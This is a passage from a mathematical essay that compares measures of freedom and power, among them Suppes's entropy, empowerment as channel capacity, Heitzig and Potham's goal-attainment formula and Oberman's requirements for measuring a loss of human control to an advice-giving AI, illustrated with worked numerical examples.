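In 1996, the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed measuring freedom by the entropy of a person's choices. His measure is the special case of Rommeswinkel's in which the person has perfect control. Each strategy then leads to one outcome, so no uncertainty remains once the strategy is known, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. If she also chooses all her options equally often, Suppes's measure is the logarithm of their number, which gives Pattanaik and Xu's ranking.

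As with equal weights, adding a good option can lower a measure based on actual behaviour. Suppose a person orders tea half the time and coffee half the time, so Suppes's measure is 1 bit. The café then adds hot chocolate, and she likes it so much that she orders it 98% of the time and tea and coffee 1% each. Suppes's measure falls to 0.16 bits, although she can still order everything she could before. Her empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1.585 bits.

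Empowerment avoids this because it replaces her actual behaviour with the behaviour that would maximise the mutual information. We can therefore derive it in two steps. First, we accept Rommeswinkel's axioms for a single player and the two from Pattanaik and Xu, so that we rank processes by mutual information. Then we rank each menu by the best process that some way of behaving could produce from it. This second step applies the indirect-utility rule to ways of behaving instead of outcomes.

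Rommeswinkel wanted to include behaviour because a choice that almost nobody dares to make may provide little freedom. But the second step discards information about behaviour and evaluates the bus passenger as if she refused half the time. Empowerment also violates Outcome Equivalence if we use it to rank processes, because it can rise when we add an action that nobody takes. The advantage of ignoring behaviour is that a strong preference doesn't count as a lack of alternatives.

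The derivation also suggests a way to include the worth of outcomes. Suppose we drop the principle of no choice, let v be the person's own valuation, and still rank menus by the best behaviour. When outcomes are certain, a menu's value is then

V = d log₂ Σ 2^(v(x)/d),

where the sum runs over the outcomes x that she can bring about. Take the woman in the lift, with d = 1. Say that opening the doors is worth 3 to her, calling an engineer 2, doing nothing or turning the light green 0, and falling −10. If she can open the doors, call an engineer or do nothing, her menu scores 3.70. The brake release adds only 0.0001 to this, whereas it added 0.415 bits to her empowerment. If a green light replaces the doors, the score falls to 2.58.

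When outcomes are certain, this ranking satisfies the extension rule, strict monotonicity and strict independence, because each outcome adds a fixed positive amount to the sum. It still violates the second half of dominance, as every monotonic measure does. The constant d determines how much variety is worth. With d = 1, eight outcomes worth 0 are as good as one outcome worth 3. When all outcomes are equally valuable, the ranking matches empowerment's.

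### Axioms for attaining goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead. They want a robot to have the objective of increasing people's power without guessing what each person currently wants. A goal is a set of states of the world that a person might want. For each goal g on a list, C_g is the probability that she would attain g if she pursued it, discounted for delay and calculated using a model of how she behaves. Heitzig and Potham propose seven axioms for combining these numbers into a measure of her power.

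1. Neutrality: only the values of C_g matter, whichever goals they belong to.
2. Power increases continuously and strictly with each C_g.
3. Independence: if a goal is equally attainable in two situations, its C_g doesn't affect how they compare.
4. Adding an unattainable goal to the list changes nothing.
5. Reliability preference: shifting some probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
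6. Delay invariance: multiplying every C_g in both situations by the same discount doesn't change how they compare.
7. Additivity: if two games don't affect each other, and each goal in the combined game consists of one goal from each, the person's power is the sum of her power in the two games.

The only measure that satisfies them, apart from the choice of unit, is

I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ, with ζ > 1.

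The first four axioms imply that power is an increasing function of a sum, with one term f(C_g) for each goal. Reliability preference makes f curve upwards. Delay invariance restricts f to positive powers, logarithms and negative powers. The last two are undefined for an unattainable goal, where C_g = 0, so f must be a positive power. Additivity requires the increasing function applied to the sum to turn products into sums, so that function must be a logarithm.

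The exponent ζ sets how strongly the measure favours reliability. At ζ = 2, two goals with 50% chances together contribute 0.5 to the sum, while two with chances of 70% and 30% together contribute 0.58. At ζ = 1, each pair contributes 1, so the reliability axiom fails.

The independence axiom here is about goals and doesn't imply independence for menus of actions. Adding an action can improve the chances of attaining some goals when it joins one menu but not when it joins another. In the earlier lamp example, adding U12 to both {d1, d2} and {d3, U34} leaves the first menu's sum at ζ = 1 unchanged at 2 but raises the second's from 1.5 to 2.5. This reverses their ranking, so this formula violates weak independence too.

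### How power relates to empowerment

To compare the formula with empowerment, consider a single step in which each sensor state is a goal and the person always picks the action most likely to attain her goal. Then C_g is the highest probability that any action gives to that state, and

I = log₂ Σ_s max_a P_a(s)^ζ.

Heitzig and Potham prove that in this setting the value at ζ = 1 is never below empowerment. The ball formula gives a short proof. Let Z be the sum in the formula at ζ = 1, and let q be the centre with probability max_a P_a(s)/Z for each state s. Each row's probability for a state is at most Z times q's, so every row is within log₂ Z of q. The capacity is the smallest radius of a ball containing all the rows, so it is at most log₂ Z.

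The formula can differ greatly from empowerment. The earlier agent with a hundred actions, each with a 1% chance of producing its own new state, has an empowerment of 0.066 bits. At ζ = 1 the formula gives 0.993 bits, almost as much as for two reliable actions, because it adds up the hundred small chances. At ζ = 2 those chances contribute almost nothing, and the formula gives −0.014 bits.

For larger ζ, Heitzig and Potham prove a similar bound. Their measure is at least the maximum of I(A;S) − (ζ − 1)H(S|A), where H(S|A) is the average uncertainty about the result once the action is known. They conjecture that similar bounds hold over several steps. The bounds can fail if the person sometimes picks the wrong action, since that lowers her power but not her empowerment.

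There is also a bound in the other direction. Suppose a person has several goals that can't be attained together. If she is very likely to attain whichever one she pursues, an observer can usually tell from the result which goal it was. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the remaining uncertainty, to derive a minimum for goal revelation from her individual power. Their closed-loop version of empowerment can't be lower than that minimum. The ability to attain many such goals thus guarantees some empowerment, but the toggle board showed that the reverse isn't true.

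Mistakes can also make extra options harmful. Suppose a person has k options, each of which attains a different goal, and she is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to pick the right one as any particular wrong one. She gets what she wants 88% of the time with two options, 60% with six and 28% with twenty. At ζ = 2, her power is 0.63, 1.09 and 0.65 bits respectively, so twenty options are hardly better than two. Weak monotonicity fails because the new options change how well she uses the old ones. Heitzig and Potham see this as an advantage, since a robot that maximises their measure wouldn't overwhelm people with options, while one that maximises empowerment would offer as many as possible.

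### Two comparisons

Adding the same button to the lamp panel affects the measures differently. The empowerment values come from the section on independence. The values in the other columns are for a person who wants one particular lamp lit and makes no mistakes.

| Buttons | Empowerment (bits) | Formula at ζ = 1 (bits) | Formula at ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U12, U34 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| U12, U34, U24 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
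| U12, U34, d1 | 1.17 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| U12, U34, U24, d1 | 1.27 | 1.32 | 0.81 |

U24 adds nothing in the goal-based columns, with or without d1, because other buttons already give lamps 2 and 4 a 50% chance. This depends on the list of goals. If lighting either lamp 2 or lamp 4 were also a goal, U24 would attain it with certainty and raise the score. Unlike empowerment, the goal-based formula satisfies Kreps's second axiom on every menu in this setting, for any ζ, because its sum has Kreps's form, with one taste for each lamp.

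At ζ = 2, the first two menus score 0 bits, the same as a menu with one button that always lights lamp 1. A fair chance at any of four lamps is then as good as certainty of getting one. Single-option menus no longer tie, since one that lights a lamp at random scores −2 bits. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 partly because they think a person's score should be as far below zero when the outcome is entirely random as it would be above zero if she had complete control. Anyone who accepts this has to give up the principle of no choice, which holds at ζ = 1.

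The other comparison, from earlier, is between two reliable options and four that each miss with probability e. Empowerment is higher for the four until e reaches about 19%. The goal-based formula compares 4(1 − e)^ζ with 2, which gives a threshold of 50% at ζ = 1 and about 29% at ζ = 2. The 50% threshold matches the earlier result for a person with one attempt at a randomly chosen goal, because at ζ = 1 the sum is the number of outcomes times her chance of success.

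To match empowerment's threshold, ζ would have to be about 3.3 with four unreliable options and about 3.7 with three, so no single exponent reproduces empowerment in general. In the earlier case where a miss always produces the other state in a pair, the four options never have less empowerment than two reliable ones. But the formula at ζ = 2 ranks them lower when the chance of a miss is between 29% and 71%, because even her best action is then too unreliable.

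### Four requirements for measuring a loss of power

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI system that can only give advice, and a person who follows its advice more often the more she relies on it. To quantify how much control she loses, Oberman sets four requirements for a measure of power.

1. The measure must not depend on a probability distribution over possible reward functions.
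2. It must reflect the ability to change outcomes, not how good the available outcomes happen to be.
3. It must be zero when the system's messages have no effect, and equal to the power of a system acting directly when the person always complies.
4. It must support a measure of loss, the gap between what the person could originally have attained and what she actually attains.

Oberman concludes that empowerment meets the first two requirements but fails the fourth, because a loss in bits doesn't measure what a person can still attain by her own standards. When the assistant in the toggle-board example makes every room unreachable, a loss index based on empowerment over the whole history would show a gain of 5.3 bits. Oberman doesn't say whether empowerment meets the third requirement.

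According to Oberman, POWER fails the first two requirements because it averages over reward functions and can be high when the agent receives rewards whatever it does. Heitzig and Potham's measure comes closer, and Oberman considers it a possible measure of human power in the model. Whether it meets the first requirement is debatable. It assigns no probabilities to goals, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that its sum can be read as an average over equally likely goals, multiplied by the number of goals. Listing a goal in several variants therefore gives it more weight.

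Oberman's own approach begins with a partial ranking. One situation offers at least as much power as another if the agent can produce every pattern of future states and actions that it could produce in the other. Equivalently, the agent can do at least as well in the first situation for every utility function. This resembles Nasser's result about menus that can imitate each other's actions. Oberman writes that all monotone measures, including empowerment, agree wherever this ranking applies. These measures can't reverse the ranking, but empowerment can turn a strict ranking into a tie, as it did with the robot's fourth command.

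### What could single out capacity?

A brief literature search found no axioms that characterise capacity itself as a ranking of menus, though it may have missed some. The nearest result was *The Category-Theoretic Arithmetic of Information* (2008), which represents capacity as an "information function" in category-theoretic terms but does not derive it from conditions on a ranking.

Many natural conditions wouldn't be enough to single out empowerment, because the goal-based formula at ζ = 1 meets them too. Both measures give every single-option menus 0 bits, never fall when an action is added, and don't rise if the agent could already imitate the new action by randomising. Under both, effective options add when two groups of actions share no outcomes, and bits add when two control panels work independently. Both are also the radius of the smallest ball around the rows, and they differ only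 in how they measure the distance from a row P to the centre q. Empowerment averages log₂ (P(s)/q(s)) over the states that P may produce, while the goal-based formula takes the largest value.

So any axioms that lead to empowerment must include one that the formula at ζ = 1 violates. The two-step derivation above gets such an axiom from mutual information, but this means evaluating people by behaviour that may be nothing like their own.

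Shannon's theorem about reliable communication gives another route to empowerment. Suppose an agent uses the same menu many times, and we count only the action sequences that an observer could distinguish, with almost no errors, by looking at the sensor readings. As the number of uses grows, the logarithm of the largest possible count, divided by the number of uses, approaches the capacity. A thousand uses of the faulty lamp switch allow roughly 2³²² distinguishable sequences. On this view, empowerment is Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule extended to noisy actions. Accepting this means agreeing that options count only if an observer can reliably tell them apart, and that many repetitions are the right test even for an agent that will act once.
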